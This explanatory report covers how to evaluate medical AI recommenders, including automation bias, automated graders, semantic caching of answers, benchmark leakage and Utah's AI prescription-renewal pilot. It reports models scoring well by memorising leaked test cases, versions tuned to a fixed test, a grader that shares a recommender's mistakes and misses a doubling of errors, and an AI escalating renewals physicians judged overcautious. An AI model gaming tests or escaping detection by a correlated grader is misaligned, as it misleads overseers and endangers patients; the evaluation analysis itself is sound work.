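A fluent explanation can make non-experts' judgments less accurate when the AI is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, with an AI system's help on either their first or second attempt. When the AI was right, its prediction and confidence score alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding a language model's explanation increased the gain to 13.4. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points without the explanation and 21.1 with it. In one case, the AI mistook a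 mole for melanoma, and the explanation described the mole's irregular shape in terms that doctors use for real melanomas.

The average still rose, because the AI was right about ten of the twelve photographs each person saw. A hospital that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy could be misled in the same way, because if 2% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time.

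Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice with a written explanation didn't reduce their accuracy, but their first answer without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Both groups did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students given the same task were more likely than the physicians to follow wrong advice. Reviewers should therefore be people who regularly make the decision in question, not just people with some medical knowledge.

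### Automated graders

An automated grader is an AI model that judges another system's output. It can read all 10,000 recommendations in a month, which no panel of experts could do. The Penda study gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as its physician raters. For errors in history-taking, agreement with the physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.283 for GPT-4.1 and 0.306 for o3, compared with 0.260 between two physicians.

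Physicians agreed more with software than with each other because their ratings contain a lot of random variation, and a comparison between two physicians includes it twice. If each physician is right 74% of the time, even a perfect grader would agree with them in only 74% of cases. Agreement with individual physicians is therefore a weak test of a grader. A better test would compare the grader with verdicts that several experts had reached independently and then adjudicated.

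Penda's AI tool reduced treatment errors by 22% according to GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% according to o3's, compared with 13% according to the physicians'. The physicians' figure may be lower because their rating mistakes hid part of the effect. If their sensitivity and specificity were both 74%, an observed fall from 57% to 50% in the share of visits with a treatment error would correspond to a true fall from about 65% to 50%, a 23% reduction.

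Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, so the other possible reason is that clinicians who followed its advice wrote the kind of treatment plan that OpenAI's models tend to approve, whether or not the plan was better. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but experts could by adjudicating a sample of the visits where the physicians and the models disagreed.

An automated grader can miss a decline in the recommender's performance if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a recommender makes 200 errors in 10,000 recommendations, and the grader is a similar model that accepts 140 of the errors because it would have made them too. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 correct recommendations, it reports 60 + 98 = 158 errors, or 1.6%. An update then adds 200 new errors, all of a kind that the grader accepts. The true error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but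 the grader reports slightly fewer errors than before (60 + 96 = 156), because there are fewer correct recommendations for it to flag wrongly.

A grader from a different company may share fewer of the recommender's mistakes, but it could still share some if both models learned from much the same medical texts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that used three graders from different model families. In the trial, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured warning light based on the three graders' average rating, and this half scored significantly higher. Because they saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. A warning light could be useful to a prescriber on the ward, but expert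 reviewers shouldn't see one because it would influence their verdict.

Graders also need testing with the exact instructions the hospital will use. In the experiment on diabetes risk, Liu and colleagues told a model how many times worse one mistake was than the other. Larger numbers mostly pushed its answers in the same direction, whichever mistake was described as worse. A grader told that missing an error is 20 times worse than raising a false objection could therefore become more lenient. Automated graders can also be too literal, as NOHARM's sometimes was.

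### Combining automated grades with expert review

Statistical methods can combine thousands of automated grades with a small expert sample. Suppose the grader objects to 4.5% of all 10,000 recommendations, but to 5.5% of the 200 that experts also review. The sample probably contains slightly more bad recommendations than usual, so the hospital should lower the experts' figure a little. The estimate is

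e + w(G − g),

where e is the error rate the experts find in the sample, G is the grader's objection rate for all recommendations, g is its rate in the sample, and w is the weight the hospital gives the grader. If the experts find five errors, e is 2.5%. With w = 1, the estimate is 2.5% + (4.5% − 5.5%) = 1.5%. This is the basic form of a method called prediction-powered inference.

The sample must be random and the experts' verdicts must be right, but the grader doesn't have to be accurate. If it objects too often, G and g rise by the same amount on average, so the excess cancels out. A poor grader can still make the estimate less precise. The table shows the standard error for a true rate of 2% and 200 expert reviews, first with w = 1 and then with the best possible weight. The last column gives the number of expert reviews needed for the same precision without a grader.

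| Grader | Standard error with w = 1 | Standard error with the best weight | Equivalent expert reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 points | 0.99 points | 200 |
| Se = 30%, Sp = 99% | 1.09 points | 0.94 points | about 220 |
| Se = 80%, Sp = 97% | 1.28 points | 0.85 points | about 270 |
| Se = 90%, Sp = 99.5% | 0.59 points | 0.54 points | about 670 |

The grader in the second row makes most of the same mistakes as the recommender, so it adds almost no information. The hospital would do better to ignore the grader in the third row than to give it a weight of 1, because its many false objections would then add more noise than information. Its best weight is about 0.35. The hospital should set the weight using results from earlier months, since four or five errors in one sample are too few to estimate it.

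A grader can find errors more easily than it can measure their rate. The grader in the third row would flag 454 of 10,000 recommendations, and 160 of those would be real errors. Experts who reviewed 150 of the flagged recommendations would find about 53 errors, compared with about 3 in 150 chosen at random from all 10,000. Reviewing flagged cases can therefore reveal a repeated flaw, such as a wrong dose for one drug, much sooner than random sampling.

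The experts still have to check cases that the grader passed. If they check 200 and find no errors, then by the rule of three up to 1.5% of the passed cases could be wrong, which would be about 140 undetected errors a month.

### Dividing the work

A hospital could use all three kinds of reviewer each month. Non-expert staff prepare the cases by confirming that each recommendation belongs to the right patient, extracting the record as it stood at the time, checking the citations, and removing names and the AI's explanation. An automated grader reads all 10,000 recommendations and picks out 150 suspicious ones. Experts judge these and the random 200 without knowing which group each case came from. Only the random 200 count towards the alarm.

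Two experts reading all 350 cases at ten minutes each need a total of about 117 hours a month before adjudication. If the second expert reads only the 200 random cases, the total falls to about 92 hours. A hospital without the staff time for either should cut the suspicious cases first, because the error-rate estimate depends on the random ones.

The hospital can test its reviewers by adding five recommendations with known errors to the review queue each month. If reviewers caught 80% of the 60 errors planted over a year, the hospital could estimate their sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, to within about ten percentage points either way. The planted errors should resemble the recommender's real mistakes, including omissions, since a reviewer who spots every tenfold overdose may still miss that nobody ordered a clotting test. The hospital must leave the planted errors out of the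 error count and make sure they can never reach a patient.

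## Reused answers, reused verdicts and reused test cases

Expert review is slow and expensive, so hospitals and suppliers have good reason to reuse its results. Software can give a stored answer to a new question, a hospital can apply an old expert verdict to a new output, and a supplier can test every version of a recommender on the same cases. Such reuse can make an error rate look lower or more certain than it is.

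### Matching a new question to a stored answer

A stored answer is a reply that software keeps from an earlier question and gives again when a new question looks similar. Programmers call this semantic caching. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, a long list of numbers (typically 1,536 for one OpenAI model, according to *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024)). Questions with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

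similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 if the vectors for two questions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the closest stored question scores above a cut-off, such as 0.90, the user gets the answer stored with it. Otherwise, a language model writes a new one. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some kinds of content need a higher cut-off than others.

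Suppose the store contains the question "What dose of enoxaparin for a 70 kg man with a clot in the leg?" A common dose of enoxaparin, a form of heparin, is 1 mg per kg every 12 hours, so the stored answer is 70 mg twice a day. A new question that rewords the stored question scores 0.91. Another that repeats the stored wording but adds "and severe kidney failure" scores 0.97. Because the kidneys clear enoxaparin, this second patient should get 70 mg only once a day, so the stored answer would double his daily dose.

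The scores are invented, but they show why adjusting the cut-off may not help. Any cut-off low enough to accept the harmless rewording also accepts the kidney question. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the general point that an added constraint can change the right answer while barely changing the question's vector. If the recommender takes kidney function from the record, two doctors might type identical questions, with a similarity of exactly 1, about patients who need different doses.

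Medical questions are hard to match even when they concern no particular patient. In *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*, Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models on 610 pairs of medical questions. For example, "Can doxycycline treat an ear infection?" and "What are the side effects of doxycycline?" counted as different. When a small general-purpose model classed two questions as the same, it was right 78% of the time, and 92% after training on medical pairs. Even after training, 8% of its matches were false, which is above the PROTECT baseline of 7.5% before counting any mistakes in the answers themselves. A ward would have a different mix of questions, so its rate of false matches could be higher or lower.

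A stricter cut-off reduces wrong answers mainly by reducing reuse. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) reports a test of about 210,000 non-medical requests run through a cache. It gives wrong answers as a share of all requests. The last column of the table is that figure divided by the share of requests that got a stored answer.

| Requests | Cut-off | Got a stored answer | Got a wrong stored answer | Share of stored answers that were wrong |
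|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

For chatbot prompts, raising the similarity cut-off from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of wrong answers, but only because it halved reuse. The answers the cache still gave were no more reliable. Some of the high-similarity matches labelled wrong proved acceptable when checked by hand, so the true error rates are probably lower than the measured rates.

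### When a stored answer is the better choice

Some questions, such as how to store an unopened insulin pen, have the same answer for everyone. For these, an answer that a pharmacist has checked can be safer than a new one from a language model, because models can give different answers to the same question. Normand and colleagues saw this variation when they ran their NHS medication reviews repeatedly.

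*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes a careful way to build such a collection. Doctors check the answers that the chatbot, CataractBot, gives eye-surgery patients. A senior surgeon then picks the best verified answers, edits them where necessary and adds them to the chatbot's knowledge base.

*Faster, deterministic answers for healthcare voice assistant with Agent Playbooks*, a customer story from Redis, which sells caching software, describes a less strict system. A behavioural-health assistant answers 70% of questions from its store, including whether a clinic offers a certain therapy. The operator sensibly keeps patient-specific content out of the store, but new answers from the language model can go into it. The story doesn't mention an expert checking each one first, and it gives no error rate.

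If a model gets a question wrong 2% of the time and the software reuses its first answer without checking it, there is a 2% chance that everyone who asks later gets a wrong answer.

Expert approval improves those odds but doesn't prevent false matches. Whether a nurse may crush a metformin tablet depends on whether it is ordinary or slow-release, not on the patient. A correct answer about one type could be dangerous if reused for the other.

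### Old verdicts on new outputs

Reusing a stored answer that an expert has approved does not add another reviewed success, though a hospital may be tempted to count it as one. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 replies marked correct, but they all come from 50 stored answers, chosen at random from a large library and used 20 times each. If the replies were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.3%, but replies that repeat the same stored answer are not independent.

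But the second to the twentieth copies of an answer add no information about whether its wording is right. In terms of the design effect, the correlation between copies is 1, so the effect is 1 + (20 − 1) × 1 = 20. The hospital has tested the wording 1,000/20 = 50 times, and with no errors in 50 tests the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

The true error rate could therefore be nearly 20 times the upper bound the hospital calculated. The same problem arises when the experts find errors. If one of the 50 answers is wrong, 20 of the 1,000 replies are wrong. The observed rate is 2% either way, but the upper bound is 9.1% for 1 error in 50 and 2.9% for 20 in 1,000.

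The 5.8% bound applies to the whole library only because the 50 answers were chosen at random. If they were the most popular ones, they may be a poor guide to the rest. If the library contains only those 50 answers, the experts have read all of it, and the only remaining doubt about the wording is whether they judged it correctly.

None of this shows that each answer suited its patient. "Give 70 mg twice a day" may be right for 19 patients and wrong for the twentieth, whose kidneys are failing. An expert has to check each sampled use against that patient's record. If the 1,000 replies went to 1,000 different patients, they can give up to 1,000 tests of fit. Errors of fit can cluster too, because an answer that ignores kidney function will be wrong for every patient with kidney failure. Experts can save some time by reading each wording once and then checking only whether it fits the patient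 in each sampled use.

Applying a verdict to text that merely resembles an approved answer is even riskier, because "Start 5 mg daily" and "Start 50 mg daily" look almost the same but differ tenfold in dose. *TweakLLM* (2025) proposes adapting stored answers to each new question. This could correct some mismatches, but it produces new text that no expert has judged. A verdict on the wording should carry over only if the text is identical and the guideline behind it hasn't changed.

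### Leaked test cases

Suppliers often test medical AI on public benchmarks. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer it couldn't work out. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models reproduced 10% to 20% of 30-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) from medical texts used in their additional training. After training on 10,000 inpatient records, models also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information. A hospital that lets a supplier train a model on its records therefore shouldn't use the same records to test it.

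Suppose a recommender's true error rate is exactly the 5% target. It should have at most a 5% chance of passing the 630-case test described earlier. If it has memorized the answers to a quarter of the cases and makes no errors on those, its chance rises to about 40%.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models, so researchers look for indirect signs of what it contains. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed 12 models only the answer choices from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best models reconstructed about one in four. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they couldn't.

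Memory may not explain the whole gap, since easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct. The effect on the overall score was small, as average accuracy on all the questions was 82.3%, only 1.3 points higher than on those the models couldn't reconstruct. Removing the answer choices made a much bigger difference, lowering average accuracy to 50.9%. A doctor who asks for a dose doesn't supply four options, so a hospital should pay more attention to the 50.9% figure.

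Even when test patients are synthetic, the answers to their cases can sometimes be found in public data. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) uses cases from a public dataset to test whether models recognize patients who need urgent care. At least 15% of the cases in its main sample had an exact duplicate elsewhere in the public data. Software with no medical knowledge, which copied the diagnosis of the most similar public case, was right 97.5% of the time.

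### Tuning to a fixed test

Reusing a private test can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a supplier tries 20 versions of a recommender on the same 630 cases and submits the best. Every version has a true error rate of 5%, so each should make about 31 errors. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically make only about 22 errors, or 3.5%, which is just low enough to pass. The chance that at least one version passes is about 60%. On 630 new cases, the submitted version would typically make about 31 errors.

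In practice, versions of the same software share many errors, so a lucky pass is less likely. But developers also fix the errors a version made on the test, which improves its score on that test more than it improves care. The supplier can use one set of cases to choose a version, but the hospital should then test that version on cases the supplier has never seen.

### Wrong reference answers

MedCalc-Bench is a public benchmark in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the facts and simple programs to calculate the reference answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found that at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes, so a perfect system would appear to be wrong at least that often. In one case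 GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin.

Ye and colleagues recalculated the answers with a newer model and asked physicians to work out 50 of the most disputed ones themselves. The physicians agreed with 74% of the new answers and 20% of the originals. Leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones.

Faulty answers can also make a system worse if the supplier trains on them. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on the recalculated ones. On the 50 physician-checked cases, the first copy was right 38.4% of the time and the second 51.9%. A model that learns a benchmark's mistakes could also score well on a test that contains the same mistakes.

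A hospital would have both problems if it used its doctors' past orders as the answer key. If 7.5% of those orders were wrong, a perfect recommender would appear to have a 7.5% error rate, and one that copied every mistake would appear to have none.

Another model can help find suspicious answers. In the exam study, all 12 models missed the same 107 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 considered the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't have clinicians confirm these judgments, and models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes.

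Correcting an answer key can become a form of tuning. Cortico found that its old labels disagreed with a reference written by AI models on 37 of 142 cases. It rewrote its labelling rules until they matched the reference on 123 of the 124 cases they still scored. On fresh cases, the new rules matched it on only 181 of 196, a disagreement rate of 7.7% instead of 0.8%. Most of the disagreements came from one group of cases. Cortico excluded that group, drew another 250 cases and got 96.6% agreement. But the cases it leaves out are harder on average, so the benchmark probably understates how often models fail with complex patients.

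### Rules for safe reuse

**Expiry dates.** Caching software from Redis and others can delete each stored answer after a set time, which limits the harm from outdated answers but doesn't prevent it. If answers expire after 90 days and a new guideline makes one of them wrong, that answer will have an average of 45 days left. Staff who get it 40 times a week between them would receive outdated advice about 260 times. The hospital should also label each answer with the guideline it relies on, so that staff can delete every affected answer on the day the guideline changes.

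Software that reuses answers should use similarity only to find a candidate answer, then check whether the answer's conditions hold for the new patient. For a dose, these might include weight, kidney function, pregnancy, allergies and other drugs. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 3,225 pairs of non-medical requests. With a similarity cut-off of 0.70 alone, 21% of the reused answers were unsafe. A cut-off of 0.99 reduced this to 0.8%, and checking conditions reduced it to between 0.2% and 0.4%, with about the same amount of safe reuse.

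One conflict should block a stored answer, because an average across ten conditions still looks good when nine match and kidney function doesn't. Pan and colleagues therefore check for outright contradictions separately. Without that check, the unsafe share in one version of their system rose from 0.37% to 0.94%. Even at 0.4%, a hospital that reused 5,000 answers a month would give about 20 unsafe ones. For doses that depend on the patient, it's safer to store the source and write a new answer each time. The system in *Continually Self-Improving Language Models for Bariatric Surgery Question–Answering* (2025) stores clinical documents this way and drops old or rarely used ones.

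A second AI model can also check doubtful matches, but it needs training on similar questions. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, an untrained checker allowed slightly more reuse than a plain cut-off at the same error rate on chatbot prompts, but did worse on web searches. After training on examples from the same source, it beat the plain cut-off in all 18 comparisons. But on several years of customer-support messages, training on old examples made the results worse because the questions had changed.

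The log should show whether each reply was new or reused. For a reused reply, it should also show which stored answer was used, who approved it and when. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the hospital can then find every patient it may have affected. The log is also needed to count how many separate tests were done, because 1,000 good replies may have come from only 50 answers.

An overall error rate can hide poor performance on new answers. If 70% of replies are reused and 0.5% of those are wrong, the overall rate is only 1.85% even when 5% of the new answers are wrong. The hospital should therefore sample new and reused replies separately. For reused replies, it should draw stored answers at random to check the wording, and individual uses at random to check whether the answer fits the case. If it sampled only uses, experts would spend most of their time on a few popular answers.

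Each evaluation needs cases that are new to both the supplier and the model, with answers from experts who judged the cases independently. Recent cases from the hospital's own wards are the obvious source, provided they date from after the model's training and the supplier has no access to them. Old cases are still useful for checking that a known fault, such as a tenfold heparin overdose, hasn't come back, but they shouldn't count towards the error rate.

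## Utah's automated prescription renewals as a worked case

Utah publishes its agreements with companies that renew prescriptions by AI, so outsiders can check what the companies had to prove. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a rule while a company tests a product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and patients began using the service in January 2026. A later agreement covers Legion Health, which renews only psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The main test in both agreements is how often physicians agree with the software, but nobody measured how often clinicians make mistakes when they renew the same prescriptions.

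### From request to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets out each step of a renewal. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic then searches Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks why she takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. It can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalate the case, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the order and can refer the order to a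 Doctronic physician.

The original list of about 190 drugs ranged from vitamins to apixaban, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding. It excluded controlled substances and injections.

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations as evidence of accuracy. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But treating a new infection is a different task from deciding whether a blood-pressure tablet is still suitable given a patient's kidney function, so the study can't establish an error rate for renewals.

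### What each company has to show

| Stage | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before the order goes out | First 250 patients, no pass mark | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement |
| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99% agreement |
| Continuing review | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

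The Legion figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic must report how often its AI approves requests, how often physicians agree and how often orders reach the pharmacy. Its stated aim is "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, but the safety schedule sets no number for this. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. Without a number fixed in advance, officials have to decide whether Doctronic's results are good enough after seeing them.

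Press accounts of the conditions differ because the state has changed the rule. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary from March 2026, reports that physicians review the first 250 patients, as in the signed agreement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports 250 requests in each group of medicines. Each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

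The new rule is better, because 250 prescriptions of all kinds might include only a handful of blood thinners.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in the second phase, but the signed agreement has physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If the reviews found no errors, the upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 0.3% with 1,000 reviews and 3% with 100.

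### What the pass marks can rule out

To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. With four, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.6%, and a system with a true rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time.

The next stage is much stricter. It requires more than 99% agreement on 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine disagreements and gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the true disagreement rate. A system with a true rate of 3% would almost certainly fail, but only after prescriptions had gone out. At that rate, the tenth disagreement should appear after about 330 requests if physicians review each case promptly. If they leave the reviews until the end, about 30 requests will already have been approved or refused against a physician's judgement.

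An excellent system could also miss these marks. Suppose the software is always right, but the reviewing physician, like the careful reviewer in the earlier examples, objects to 3% of sound decisions. The disagreement rate is then 3%, so the system also has a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. Even if the physician objects to only 1% of sound decisions, the system passes the second stage less than half the time. A company that passes both stages may have very good software or lenient reviewers. The state could find out which by adding known errors to the review queue.

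Doctronic's continuing review is too small to detect a low error rate reliably. The service received 2,317 requests in its first nine months, or about 257 a month, so a 5% to 10% sample is about 13 to 26 cases a month. If 4% of decisions were wrong, reviewers checking 26 cases a month would find no errors in about a third of months, and reviewers checking 13 would find none in more than half. Even if reviewers found no errors for a year, a true error rate of 1% to 2% would still be plausible, depending on the sample size.

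A percentage is a poor way to set a sample size, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases reviewed. To review 200 cases a month, Doctronic's physicians would have to read nearly four-fifths of current requests, so they might as well read them all. If the service grew to 10,000 requests a month, a 2% sample would provide the 200 cases.

### The first five months

In May, the state published early results from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages, which the table converts to counts per 1,000 requests.

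| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| – first physician approves | 655 |
| – first physician wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| – neither approves | 22 |
| AI escalates | 280 |
| – physician considers this appropriate | 193 |
| – physician considers this overcautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97%. Neither figure would meet Legion's first pass mark, which allows only four disagreements in 250 cases. In that many cases, 91% agreement means 22 or 23 disagreements, and 97% means seven or eight.

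The rise from 91% to 97% is no evidence that the AI did better than the first physicians thought, because the second physicians saw only the cases that the first had declined to approve. If a is the first agreement rate and s is the share of objections that the second physician overturns, the final rate is

a + (1 − a)s.

Here that is 0.91 + 0.09 × 2/3 = 0.97. Since s can't be negative, the result can't be lower than a. Nobody asked the second physicians about the 655 renewals that the first had approved. If they had wanted more information in 6% of those, they would have added 39 objections, nearly as many as the 43 they removed.

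Counting either physician's approval as enough also lets more errors through. Suppose each physician catches 80% of unsafe renewals and their mistakes are independent. One physician alone would approve 20% of the unsafe renewals. At least one of two physicians would approve 36% of them (1 − 0.8²).

Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap to expected disagreement between reviewers, and some of the first physicians' requests may well have been unnecessary. To find out how often physicians disagree, the state would need two of them to independently judge the same random sample of renewals, including those that look fine. Under the state's own guidance, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies' public reports should compare the AI's disagreement rate with a measured rate of disagreement between humans. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated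 slide deck for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other, but it gives no figures.

Even a proper comparison of that kind would leave out errors that both the AI and the physicians miss. Physicians judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered, and when they didn't approve one, it was because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewals are unsafe because of a blood test result that neither the AI nor the physician has seen. The two could agree on all 1,000, while an expert with the full record would find an error rate of 5%.

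Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it approved all 87 overcautious escalations in the table, the approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. Those extra approvals would come from a changed system and would include cases previously treated as doubtful, so physicians should review them afresh. The state is in no hurry for this change and describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

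About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

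### The figures from October

On 22 October the public radio station KUER published data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the report, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which it recommended renewal during the first five months. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Many of the 2,317 requests may have ended before the AI made a decision, for instance because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up.

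In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. The error rate depends on how many renewals they reviewed. Thirteen in 600 would be 2.2%, with an upper bound of about 3.4%, and 13 in 300 would be 4.3%. The true number of unsafe renewals could be higher, because a renewal counts only if both physicians object. If each physician independently catches 80% of unsafe renewals, both will catch only 64% of them, and 13 flags would suggest about 20 unsafe renewals.

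Doctronic has publicly reported 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The absence of adverse events is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that errors are rare. Even if a tenth of 600 renewals had been wrong, one would expect less than one injury at the rate of injuries per error in the 1995 Boston study, and Doctronic might not hear about it.

The state has begun checking the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians. In October it also announced new health care pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One of the new pilots treats mild acne, which involves starting a drug, and mistakes may be harder to spot there than in a renewal. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the office must decide on any continuation.

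At the current pace, the rule of 250 prescriptions per medication group could keep much of Doctronic's list under full review for years. The signed list has at least nine classes of drug. If the state uses these as its groups, physicians will need to review at least 2,250 prescriptions, which would take nearly three years at fewer than 600 every nine months. Rarely used classes would take longer. The delay isn't bad for safety, but the company will presumably want to move faster.

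### Objections and replies

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In the spring, 11 of its members asked the state to halt the pilot. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because side effects, interactions and the patient's condition can change. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, gave the example of a patient on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer. Perrone reported in July that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor.

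State officials declined to stop the program. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) called such agreements controlled tests of safety and pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company was following the process as designed (News From The States). Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, replied that Doctronic had, if anything, been too cautious so far (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The state also removed two drugs from the program, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches), and set up a working group with the board.

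Pointing to physician review answers the worry while the review lasts, but it doesn't help the state decide when to end the review. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

A more basic objection is that the system may lack records it needs. In August, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents don't show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient may not know that her kidney function has fallen, and a record of dispensed drugs won't show it.

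The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had addressed this point in May. The office argued that ordinary renewals often rest on little information too. A busy clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. Strictly requiring full records would also exclude many people, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and ask those who refuse why.

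This is a kind of baseline argument, but it compares the information people have when they renew a drug rather than how often they decide wrongly. Officials acknowledged that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. They also conceded that missing information generally matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. For blood thinners, they proposed asking about bleeding before every refill, keeping current laboratory results on file and requiring regular physician visits. Those conditions address Smith's ulcer example more directly than any comparison with busy clinics does.

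Responsibility is also in dispute. Jaiswal and colleagues reported that Doctronic's terms of service deny a physician–patient relationship and cap damages. Officials had already proposed in May that the company delete its malpractice waiver and stop applying the cap to renewals. They now say that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that patients keep their legal remedies. Clear liability gives the company a reason to avoid errors, but no one can derive an error rate from it.

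### What a baseline would have required

Utah could have measured the baseline before launch or during the first phase with an audit like the one described earlier. The audit would have covered ordinary renewals from Utah clinics and telehealth services for the drugs on Doctronic's list. Experts would have counted an error whenever a prescriber renewed a drug the patient should have stopped, kept a dose that no longer fit, ignored an overdue blood test or refused a renewal the patient needed.

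If Utah's clinics miss needed kidney checks about as often as the general practices in the PINCER protocol (one patient in five), physicians who agree with the AI may be repeating a common mistake. In that case, an AI that reliably asked for the tests could easily outperform the physicians.

Doctronic interviews patients, so it can't simply run on old records. Patients who ask a clinic for a renewal could also complete the chatbot's interview, with its decision hidden from the clinic. The experts would then judge both decisions blind. They would see the patient's full record, so they would notice when the chatbot had failed to ask about something important.

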